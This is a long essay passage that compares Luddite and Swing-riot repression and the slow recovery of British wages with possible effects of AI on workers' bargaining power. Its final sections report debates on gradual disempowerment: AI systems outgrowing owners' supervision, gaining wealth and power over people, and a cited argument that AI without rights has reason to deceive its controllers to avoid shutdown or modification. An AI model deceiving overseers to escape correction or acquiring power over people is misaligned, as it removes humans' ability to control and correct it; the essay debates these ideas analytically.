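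### Troops, spies and the Frame Breaking Act

In 1812 the government deployed about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, who probably never had more than a few thousand active members. Hobsbawm points out that the Duke of Wellington had taken a much smaller army to fight Napoleon's forces in Spain and Portugal in 1808. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) reports that the government also sent large numbers of spies into the most restless districts and built 155 barracks in industrial areas between 1792 and 1815.

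Soldiers could guard a mill but not thousands of cottages, and in Nottinghamshire nobody would name the frame breakers. Parliament tried to change this with the Frame Breaking Act of 20 March 1812. (Horn dates it to 14 February, but Parliament was still debating the bill two weeks later.) Under the act, anyone who broke a stocking or lace frame, or forced their way into a building intending to break one, could hang.

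The Act also tried to make people report damage to frames and testify about it. A householder who kept a frame belonging to someone else had 24 hours to tell the owner it had been damaged, provided the owner or an agent lived within twelve miles. The householder then had to go before a magistrate within 48 hours of learning of the damage and answer questions on oath. A court could fine or jail anyone who failed to do so. Many knitters worked at home on rented frames, so this duty fell on the people who had been keeping quiet.

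Hansard's reports of the debates show that some MPs expected the death penalty to make the silence worse. One argued that the rioters were so loyal to one another that the authorities had not yet detected a single one, and that the threat of hanging would give them another reason to stick together. Another pointed out on 20 February that witnesses had been hard to find even when the penalty was only transportation. He also complained that the home secretary would not promise that his own bill would work. The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill a week later in his first speech to the Lords, and said that convicting a starving man under such a law would take a jury of butchers.

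Wikipedia's *Destruction of Stocking Frames, etc. Act 1812* reports that judges seem not to have passed any death sentences under the new law, because they preferred to use older ones. The law covered only the hosiery and lace trades, so it did not apply to men who broke shearing frames in Yorkshire or power looms in Lancashire. In December 1813 the Commons debated the *Frame Breakers' Bill*, which replaced hanging with transportation for life. Parliament restored the death penalty in 1817, in an act for the *Punishment of persons destroying stocking or lace frames* that was to run until August 1820.

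### The York trials and the Swing sentences

The authorities had more success in Yorkshire. A special court sat at York Castle from 2 to 12 January 1813, and WorldCat's entry for the official report of the trials lists 64 accused. *5th January 1813* (2013), a post on the blog Luddite Bicentenary, reprints an account by Henry Hobhouse, a government lawyer, of the first trial, of four men for burglary. The trial lasted from ten in the morning until nearly seven in the evening. The jury took about ten minutes to convict all four, but asked for mercy for John Lumb, partly because he had carried no weapon and worn no disguise. He later received a reprieve.

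The next day the court tried George Mellor, Thomas Smith and William Thorpe for the murder of the mill owner William Horsfall. The main witness was an accomplice, Benjamin Walker. The trial took eleven hours, and the authorities hanged all three men two days later, according to Executed Today's *1813*. The *Leeds Mercury* reported that two troops of cavalry stood in front of the gallows and infantry at the castle entrances to prevent a rescue.

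On 12 January the judge sentenced the remaining prisoners, among them six men convicted over unlawful oaths. Four days later 14 more men were hanged, seven at a time, bringing the total at York to 17. Five of the 14 were hanged for the attack on Rawfolds mill and the other nine for burglary or robbery. Executed Today reports that the 14 left 13 widows and 56 children.

In March the prosecutor dropped a remaining case and told the jury that the county was now tranquil as a result of "those severe but necessary examples", in a speech that Luddite Bicentenary reprints. This is doubtful, because most of the attacks had ended by late April 1812, more than eight months before the hangings. The troops and the defeat at Rawfolds probably did more to stop them. By then the croppers had also rid most small dressing shops of shearing frames, so they had fewer easy targets left. In the Midlands, frame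 breaking had died down before the new capital law passed. Horn records that it started again in the winter of 1812–13, in 1814 and in 1816, when Luddites destroyed a few hundred more frames.

Horn, drawing on George Rudé, counts more than thirty Luddites hanged in 1812 and 1813. Wikipedia gives 60 to 70 for the two years when the 1812 Act was in force, but Horn's figure is safer.

After the Swing riots, the authorities hanged 19 people and transported 481 to Australia, according to Randall, and Horn adds that nearly 650 went to prison. Many of the other 800 or so of the nearly 2,000 cases presumably ended in acquittal. Hobsbawm and Rudé wrote that no comparable movement, including Luddism, had paid "such a bitter price". The authorities probably hanged more Luddites than Swing rioters, so that claim can only be true because they transported so many of the labourers.

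### Why the state took the owners' side

Hobsbawm argues that the state's attitude to machinery changed with the English Revolution of 1640 to 1660. Earlier governments had been hostile to machines that deprived people of their livelihoods. After 1660 governments encouraged profitable enterprise, whatever harm it did to society. But he says manufacturers could not rely on this support for another century or so, because landlords, merchants and financiers had more influence. When West Country weavers rioted in 1726 and 1727, ministers dismissed any suggestion of sedition and encouraged the two sides to settle.

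Ministers were much harsher in 1812, and a change of attitude in 1660 can't explain why. Manufacturers had become richer and more influential by then, as Hobsbawm says. The French Revolution had also happened, and Britain was at war with France, so a dispute over wages could look like the start of an uprising. Fear of revolt could evidently make a government more brutal as well as more generous.

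Local magistrates were often more sympathetic. West Country clothiers complained that most magistrates favoured the weavers, and in 1830 Lord Melbourne rebuked the many who advised farmers to stop using threshing machines. Hobsbawm and Rudé thought the repression of the Swing riots ended the landowners' older sense of duty to the poor. Randall says he and a colleague have questioned this.

### The riots and the Reform Act

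The government that crushed the Swing riots was also trying to reform Parliament. The Whigs, who favoured limited reform, took office in November 1830, when the riots were at their height. In March 1831 their bill passed a vote in the Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then obtained a general election, which was in effect a referendum on reform.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots affected the result. Their test draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Frightened rulers can promise better treatment, but everyone knows they may break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving people the vote is harder to undo, so it is a more convincing concession.

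Aidt and Franck located 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won in 1831, allowing for the party's results in 1826, the local MPs' earlier votes on reform, the power of local patrons and the kinds of work people did.

Each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. The average constituency had 9.5 riots, so the average effect was about 4.5 points. The reformers' share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck write that the riots explain about half of this rise, but these figures imply closer to a third.

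Two other methods gave larger estimates. When Aidt and Franck compared constituencies that had more than one riot with otherwise similar ones that had one or none, the riots seemed to add about 14 points where they occurred. This would account for most of the national rise.

Their third method used the walking time to each constituency from Sevenoaks in Kent, where they place the first riots. The unrest spread along the roads, so distant places had fewer riots for a reason that should have been unrelated to their politics. With this method, they estimated the effect of each riot at 2.5 points, or 24 points for an average constituency, which is far more than the whole rise.

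Aidt and Franck conclude that the reformers would not have won a majority without the riots, but that conclusion depends on which estimate is used. By the smallest estimate, the reformers would still have won about 52 percent of English seats. The largest estimate is valid only if distance from Sevenoaks affected the election through the riots alone, but places far from Sevenoaks are also generally far from London and differ in many other ways.

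To guard against this, Aidt and Franck allowed for each constituency's links to London and checked that neither distance nor riots predicted the 1830 result, which came before most of the unrest. However, once they also allowed for latitude and longitude, distance no longer predicted the number of riots well, so the size of the estimated effect is unreliable. A statistical test designed for this problem still found an effect.

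The voters' motives are harder to establish. Voters may have feared a revolution, as Aidt and Franck believe, pitied the labourers, or admired the Whigs for restoring order. Reformers did better in counties where the courts gave harsher sentences, but worse where the government set up special courts to try rioters. Allowing for these differences did not reduce the estimated effect of the riots.

*What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), a later paper by the same economists, weakens the case somewhat. It finds that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part in how MPs voted in March 1831, before the election. Violence in towns had some influence on MPs, but violence in the countryside did not. Both papers could be right, since voters in market towns could see the burning hayricks, while their MPs in London only read about them.

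The bill also had to pass the House of Lords, which rejected it that autumn. After unrest in the industrial towns in May 1832, the king promised to create enough new lords to pass it if necessary. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would have reformed itself eventually without the Swing riots, but not in 1832. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, which they wrote with other colleagues, finds that threats of revolution also led to reforms in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

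The labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The Act raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent, mainly by adding men with some property. In Aidt and Franck's interpretation, the riots helped to bring about the reform because voters hoped that a limited change would satisfy middle-class and upper-class critics who might otherwise have used the riots to start a revolution.

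### Machine breaking in revolutionary France

Horn argues that fear of revolt held back machinery much more in France than in England. On 14 July 1789, as a crowd in Paris stormed the Bastille, woollen workers broke into workshops at Rouen in Normandy and wrecked spinning machines built on English models. By the end of October, crowds in and around Rouen had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies. A significant number of the people arrested were soldiers.

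At Troyes in September a crowd murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, whom placards had accused of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers decided to ban machine spinning, although this would put at least 800 people out of work. Several firms quietly dropped their plans to buy machines. At Saint-Étienne a crowd burned the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, who had spent 5,000 livres on machinery for making forks, buckles and other metal goods. Troops arrived too late to stop them, perhaps on purpose. Sauvade said that the authorities refused to look for the culprits because they did not want to disturb an uneasy peace. He later moved his business to another region.

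Horn contrasts him with James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny. Crowds in Lancashire destroyed Hargreaves's machines, and he moved to Nottinghamshire, which was also known for machine breaking. Horn thinks English manufacturers could take such risks because they trusted the state to protect them. French manufacturers and officials had seen crowds bring down a government, so they were more careful about forcing machines on people.

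The historians Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, by contrast, thought workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle to machines in France. The government punished later attacks severely and compensated the owners. Horn accepts that war, poor transport and shortages of raw materials and skilled workers also delayed French industry. His best evidence that workers' hostility mattered is a 1791 petition in which manufacturers at Troyes said they had stopped investing partly because rioters often attacked machines. But the manufacturers were asking the National Assembly for money, so they had a reason to blame someone else.

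Even if Horn is right, the hand workers gained only about ten years. French manufacturers started buying machines again when Napoleon took power, because they believed the workers were now under control.

### People who could refuse

In England the people who enforced the law mostly did as the government wanted. One soldier inside Rawfolds mill refused to fire because he might hit some of his brothers. The rest of the garrison drove off the attackers, and a court martial had him flogged. At York an accomplice's evidence helped to hang three men. Human refusal is not a dependable check on the state, or the Luddites would have done much better.

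However, using force required so many people that it strained governments' resources and its results were uncertain. Troops guarding mills could not fight in Spain. In Nottinghamshire, neighbours stayed silent despite a large reward fund and the threat of prison. No government could know beforehand whether enough soldiers, witnesses and jurors would cooperate, and in parts of France in 1789 too few did.

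An invented example shows how this uncertainty could lead a government to make concessions. Suppose the government would lose 30, in whatever units it cares about, by meeting a crowd's demands. Repression would lose it 10, with a 5 percent chance that the troops refuse to act and the government falls, a further loss of 1,000. The expected loss from repression is 10 + 0.05 × 1,000, or 60, which is more than 30, so the government gives in.

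If machines cut the direct cost of repression to 5 and the chance of failure to 1 percent, the expected cost falls to 15, and the government rejects the same demands from the same crowd. Most of the change comes from the lower risk of mutiny, so replacing soldiers could weaken a crowd's leverage considerably even if soldiers rarely refuse orders.

An enemy might hack a ruler's automated forces, or the people who maintained the software might use those forces to seize power. These new dangers might make a ruler hesitate to automate, but they would not give ordinary people any bargaining power.

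### Automated surveillance and weapons

Human soldiers can still bring down a government by refusing orders. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar urged the security forces to disobey orders to shoot protesters, then joined the protests. The president fled within days, but the army then took power. In Iran in January 2026, the security forces obeyed orders and killed thousands of protesters.

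States have so far automated surveillance of their own people more than the use of force against them. London's Metropolitan Police reported that live facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and led to 962 arrests. Officers still decide whether to stop the people the software picks out. A bill the British government introduced in 2025 would let police forbid people at some protests to conceal their identity, as the Luddites at Marsh did by blackening their faces.

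Software can also do some of an informer's work. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. A Nottinghamshire knitter could protect a neighbour by saying nothing, but silence from neighbours can't protect someone whose own messages are the evidence.

Since February 2025, European Union law has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. The law does not apply to military or national security uses.

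Weapons are becoming more autonomous, mainly for use in war. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, according to many estimates. People steer most of these drones, but some can finish an attack on their own if jamming cuts the radio link. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only remotely controlled drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers.

For now, a government needs large numbers of officers to police a crowd, because they have to move people, arrest some of them and guard the prisoners. A ruler willing to kill protesters indiscriminately could manage with fewer.

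Governments have made several commitments to human control of weapons. A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though it does not say that a person must approve every strike. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A year later 156 countries voted in a United Nations committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia opposed the resolution. In February 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain on military AI signed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for such weapons. The United States and China did not sign.

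These commitments mostly concern war, so they would do little for protesters facing their own government. A rule that a human must approve each attack also preserves much less of the old check than it may seem. In 1812 the government had to rely on thousands of soldiers, many from the same kinds of families as the Luddites. If one officer can direct a large automated force, a ruler needs only one who will obey. None of the military commitments specifies how many people must take part in a decision.

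## Whether workers regained power, and whether people would again

The British state defeated the machine breakers, but working people later regained power. By 1900 most British men could vote, unions could strike legally, and the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) was more than double its 1840 level. This recovery is the best historical evidence against the permanence premise, which is that people do not get back the influence they lose. But it came too late for most of the people whose work the machines had taken over, and it happened while employers needed more and more workers.

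### Within a weaver's lifetime

Handloom weavers never recovered. Acemoglu and Johnson put their real wages in 1820 at about a quarter of their level in the best years, and their pay kept falling after that. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 would have been 59 in 1840, about when wages in general began to keep up with output, and 86 in 1867, when Parliament first gave the vote to many working men in the towns. Women who had spun by hand had even less chance of seeing a recovery, since Britain did not give women the vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

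Cotton weaving did better as a trade than the handloom weavers did, because it moved into factories and grew, but its pay took a long time to improve. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that the average cotton worker, in factories and at home, earned 200 old pence a week in 1806 and 108 in 1820. Factory workers' real wages then rose little until about 1850. Cotton unions later negotiated wage lists and won back some bargaining power, but mostly for workers who had never used a handloom.

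Wage figures also don't measure living conditions in the factory towns. Bradford grew from 29,000 people to 77,000 between 1801 and 1831, and in parts of Manchester 7,095 people shared 33 privies. Conditions in the cities may have worsened until the 1850s, even after wages had started to rise.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that England's factory owners were getting rich while their workers gained nothing. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) argues that Engels was largely right about the preceding decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

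| Period | Growth in output per worker, percent a year | Growth in real wages, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Most of the early gains went to owners of capital. By Allen's estimates, profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent and did not recover until around 1900.

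Other economic historians dispute these figures. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen says, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and Johnson list estimates of real wage growth from 1770 to 1833 that range from 8 to 40 percent, depending on whose wage and price figures one uses. They prefer Allen's prices to Clark's. They report that nearly everyone agrees wages rose steadily from the mid or late 1830s, so the dispute is mostly about how bad the earlier period was.

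Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than their output, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the things workers made got cheaper relative to the things they bought. Suppose a mill worker makes twice as much cloth as before and the price of cloth halves. The mill takes in the same money per worker and pays the same wage, which now buys twice as much cloth but no more bread. If Crafts is right, the pause is weaker evidence about employers' power over workers in general, though workers suffered no less from it. Handloom weavers' pay collapsed whether or not he is right.

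### Why pay began to rise

Allen's explanation is about investment. New machinery made capital more profitable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of these profits, but for decades there was too little capital to equip the whole workforce for the new methods. As investment caught up, each worker had more equipment and added more to output, so employers were willing to pay more for workers. Allen estimates that growth in capital per worker contributed almost three times as much to growth in output per worker in 1830–1860 as in 1800–1830. His model, which includes no unions or voters, reproduces both the pause and the recovery.

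Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the work that the new technology created for people. They point out that a machine can greatly raise average output per worker without making employers want more workers. Suppose ten people weave 100 yards of cloth a day by hand. The average is 10 yards each, and an eleventh weaver would add about 10 more. If two people running machines then weave 1,000 yards a day, the average is 500 yards, but a third person might add nothing. Employers decide whether to hire, and how much to pay, based on what the extra person would add.

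Additional workers became valuable again when technology created new tasks that only people could do. Acemoglu and Johnson think this began with the railways of the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. American methods based on standard parts let people without craft training do technical jobs. In 1847, at the height of railway building, about 250,000 men worked on new lines, roughly the number of handloom cotton weavers at that trade's peak. Much of the building work was temporary, but the finished railways needed permanent staff.

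But Acemoglu and Johnson think that, besides new tasks, workers needed the power to claim a share of what they produced, and that unions and the vote gave them this power. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative makes the stronger claim that without such power, workers are unlikely to benefit even from technology that creates new tasks.

### Higher pay came before the vote

The order of events does not fit the strong version of that claim. Wages were rising steadily by 1840, when very few workers could vote. In 1842 the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, presented a petition with more than three million signatures, and the Commons refused to hear them. Parliament extended the vote to many urban working men in 1867 and to many rural ones in 1884. Unions had been legal since 1824, but the law did not properly protect their funds until 1871 or peaceful picketing until 1875. Even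 in the early 1890s, only about one worker in ten belonged to a union.

The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that power may have helped workers catch up once employers needed them. Between 1830 and 1860, when workers had little formal power, their pay rose more slowly than output. Between 1860 and 1900, as they gained votes and secure unions, it rose faster than output. Power may not explain the change, because Allen's model predicts much the same pattern from investment alone, and cheap American wheat also increased what wages could buy after about 1870.

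Factory laws are the main exception to this order. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited older children's hours and sent inspectors to check. An Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile factories to ten hours a day. None of these workers could vote, and few had a union. Campaigners, some of them Tory landowners who disliked mill owners, persuaded Parliament to protect them anyway. This is good evidence that a state will sometimes help people who have little leverage over it.

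Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* goes further and credits England with learning from the weavers' collapse. It cites the 1833 Act, the Reform Act that gave Manchester its first MPs, and the repeal of the Corn Laws in the 1840s, which made bread cheaper. These reforms helped working people, but the weavers still had no minimum wage, and most could not vote.

The recovery wasn't permanent either. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) finds that average real wages in Britain and the United States grew from 1840 until the 1970s and were then flat again, while output per worker kept growing. Nearly every adult in both countries could vote by then, so votes alone evidently don't keep pay rising with output. But unions also grew weaker in the same decades, as Acemoglu and Johnson's account would predict.

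### If AI can do the new jobs too

A railway company in 1850 could not buy a machine to do a clerk's job, so it had to hire people, and the children of displaced weavers could learn to do the work. AI might not repeat this part of the recovery. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Knowable Magazine that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could perform any cognitive task, which might leave "few unique economic roles for human workers". A new industry would still create new tasks, as the railways did, but its owners could give them to AI from the start.

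In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how this could affect wages. They treat human work as a set of tasks of varying complexity, with machines gradually able to do more complex ones. If there is no limit to the complexity of tasks people can do, and enough of those tasks are very complex, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can rise for years before the collapse, which would make the danger easy to miss.

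An invented example shows how wages can rise before they collapse. Suppose a product takes two steps and each step takes a person an hour, so an hour of work is worth half a product. Machines then become able to do one step at a cost of a tenth of a product. A person can now complete a whole product by working for an hour on the other step, and that hour is worth 0.9 of a product after subtracting the machine's cost. If employers compete for workers, wages nearly double. Once machines can also do the other step at the same cost, no employer will pay more than 0.1 of a product for an hour of anyone's work.

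The cotton industry went through something similar. Spinning machines made weavers' work more valuable, and power looms later took over that work. Korinek and Suh also find that wages can fall well before full automation, if machines push people out of tasks faster than investment makes those people useful elsewhere. Handloom weavers' pay likewise collapsed while there were still few power looms.

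The mechanism in Allen's account of the recovery would also work differently with AI. More capital per worker raised wages after 1840 because the looms and locomotives needed people to run them. If companies can instead buy AI systems and robots that do a worker's whole job, further investment increases the competition workers face.

### What might keep people in demand

One answer is that customers will want a person for some jobs even if a machine could do them. Korinek mentions psychotherapists, childcare providers and religious counsellors. Such preferences could last indefinitely, which would keep some people's work valuable however capable AI became. But pay in these jobs could fall if millions of former clerks and programmers crowded into them, as spinners crowded into weaving. Customers would also need a source of income to pay for these services.

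Developers could also design AI to make people more useful instead of replacing them. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the direction of technology is a choice. David Autor, an economist at MIT, gives the example of an AI tool that let health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound take high-quality scans, a job that doctors usually do. Heating technicians can use a chatbot to diagnose faults that they once had to phone an expert about. These are new tasks for people without a doctor's or an engineer's training. But they depend on the AI needing somebody to hold the scanner or open the boiler, and capable robots could end that need. A company also has little reason to choose a tool that needs a worker if another tool does the whole job for less.

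Slow adoption would give people more time. After Horrocks's early power looms, factories took about half a century to replace most cotton handloom weavers, and cautious managers, old software and professional licences are still obstacles to adopting AI. But as with the threshing machine, a delay helps people only if other work or support arrives in the meantime.

People could also live on something other than wages. Korinek suggests that governments may eventually need to pay a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Britain did something like this in 1909, when it began paying poor people over 70 a pension of up to five shillings a week. But other people's work paid for those pensions, as it does for pensions today. People who lived on the profits of AI would be more like citizens of the oil-funded states.

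Ownership might be safer, because a shareholder doesn't have to ask the government for an income every year. But it protects people only if what they own keeps its value. Many handloom weavers owned their looms, which lost their value along with the weavers' skill. Wide ownership of AI companies would also have to start while ordinary people still had savings to invest or enough political influence to obtain shares. And it would restore only part of what people had lost, since small shareholders can't stop production the way striking workers can.

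### Hiring since 2022

The best-known evidence on whether AI is already reducing the need for people comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by "exposure", meaning how far AI could do or assist with their tasks. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations also grew, by about 4 percent.

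Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell about 11 percent from its 2022 level, while employment in the less exposed ones grew about 10 percent. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it appeared in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

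Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so a general slowdown in hiring does not fully explain it. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper that uses government records, also finds a fall in employment, of 12 percent over ten quarters among 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries and states most exposed to AI.

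Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it is too early to blame AI, because the jobs most exposed to it are also the easiest to do from home, and firms may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely see. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap remains when they allow for remote work, so the two teams still disagree.

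The missing jobs have not produced a jump in unemployment among recent graduates either. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found none in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This is consistent with the payroll figures, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

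Evidence from France is similar. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a Banque de France study, finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the study's figure as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily does not differ noticeably from that at other firms. An earlier French study, *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), found that firms' sales and employment grew after they adopted AI, though some of that growth may have come at the expense of competitors. Employment rose with uses such as computer security and fell with uses such as administration.

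*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. The study could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade disputes with the United States. The Bank of Canada finds that people in exposed jobs have faced a greater risk of unemployment since 2019 because unemployed people take longer to find a job, not because more people are losing or leaving one. A later Statistics Canada study, which MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, also cast doubt on AI as the explanation for young people's difficulties in finding work.

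There is also a little evidence of new work. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent, fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data. These jobs look like the new tasks that helped workers after 1840, but nobody knows how long data labelling will require people. The survey also misses anyone who never found out that a firm had decided not to hire them.

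These studies make it unlikely that AI had caused mass unemployment by the middle of 2026, but they provide much less evidence about bargaining power. Cotton firms gave out work to more handloom weavers in 1813 than in 1806, so a study of employment alone would have missed the collapse in their pay. Today's pattern is almost the reverse, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues find fewer young people in exposed jobs but no matching fall in base pay. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and employers often avoid cutting current employees' pay. Three and a half years is also a short time, and an observer that long after Horrocks patented his improved loom in 1803 would have seen very few power looms.

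### When full automation might come

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI could do all human work, or whether it will. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and asked about this in two ways. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. The definitions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests many respondents had no settled view. They also answered before most of the recent progress in AI, so many might now give earlier dates.

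Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, helped write a scenario in which AGI is causing millions of job losses by 2027. He has since told Knowable Magazine that it might take a few years longer. Erik Brynjolfsson considers an AI "job apocalypse" unlikely, although he expects entry-level jobs to suffer, according to a Washington Post interview that Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) summarizes. He bases his view partly on the lack of job destruction so far, which is weak evidence about systems that companies have not yet built.

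Whether people could prepare depends greatly on when full automation comes. If it comes in 2116, they have about ninety years, roughly the time between the Luddite attacks and the British labour movement of 1900, which had votes and legal unions. If it comes soon after 2030, voters in most democracies will have only one or two more general elections before employers can do without their labour.

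## From one trade to humankind: does the comparison carry over?

Full automation, whenever it comes, would put nearly everyone in the position of the croppers and handloom weavers. But the croppers were a small trade in a country that still needed almost everyone else's work, so their fate may be a poor guide to what would happen to people in general. Critics doubt the comparison for several reasons, and some think other groups are better precedents.

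### Machines that belonged to somebody

A shearing frame had no goals, and the power a cropper lost to it went to its owner. In the history of mechanization, no machine has taken control from its owners. If AI stays property, some people should likewise still be in charge.

In an online discussion with Kulveit and colleagues, a critic asked how shareholders would ever lose their purchasing power. Most shareholders have little idea what their companies are doing but still receive the profits, and the critic expected the same of companies run by AI. The critic also wondered why no politician would win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues to AI.

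Jan Kulveit gave the best answer in a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people can keep formal power after they have lost real power. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs duties in the thirteenth century. The king then had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money, but today's king has almost none of that power. Kulveit expects government AI systems to serve the institution, with the people nominally in charge approving whatever the systems propose. Having the systems serve one person instead, such as a president, would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and he thinks both officials and citizens would fight it.

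One question in the notes is why the people in charge wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Also, the king's lost revenue went to ministers and voters, not to a machine.

For everyone to lose, something else has to go wrong. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for any owner to supervise. One co-author adds that owners might knowingly accept a bad bargain: they are rich and powerful for a hundred years, and then their AI does as it pleases. Each owner who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same, because anyone who refused might lose too much power in the short run to have any influence later.

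The law could also change. Another of the authors expects the rule against strong property rights for AI systems to fail before any other safeguard. Some people already want to change that rule. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that AI systems without legal rights have a reason to deceive whoever controls them, because revealing different aims could get them shut down or modified.

AI systems that start with a small share of wealth could eventually own most of it. Suppose they own 1 percent of all wealth and reinvest everything it earns, so their wealth grows by 10 percent a year. People own the other 99 percent but spend half of what it earns, so theirs grows by 5 percent a year. The AI systems would own more than people after about 99 years. A government could prevent this with a tax, if it still wanted to. Another argument in the notes is that competition between AI systems would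 push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. But companies face competition too, and some still make enough profit to grow.

So much depends on whether AI stays property and whether its owners can still control it. The history of machine breaking can't answer either question, because neither was ever in doubt for a loom. It does show that people who don't own the machines can take little comfort in knowing that someone else owns and controls them. As one reply to the notes points out, a pensioner who loses her pension may starve, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living.

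### Barnett's aristocrats

Kulveit and colleagues think people would suffer an enormous loss if they could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends, even if they lived as well as they do now. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, disagreed in a comment on the paper. He wrote that the English aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and that hardly anyone thinks this was bad. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy was growing. Other people, whose lives mattered just as much, also gained. Barnett thinks AI systems could gain power over people in the same peaceful way, and may themselves deserve moral consideration.

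Another commenter asked what people would have left to trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property, such as land and investments, and could live on it as retired people do. He also pointed out that each of us is already helpless against the rest of humanity combined, but that we don't live in fear because the law protects us. The commenter was not convinced, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system to keep people out of their habitat.

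The handloom weavers are a counterexample to Barnett's aristocrats. They also lost ground in a growing economy, but they lost most of their pay too. The aristocrats did better because they owned things that other people still wanted, especially land, some of which had coal under it or towns on it. A weaver owned a loom at most. Most people today own more than a weaver did, but billions of them still depend mainly on being able to work. The aristocrats may be a guide to what will happen to people with large fortunes, but the weavers are a better guide for everyone else.

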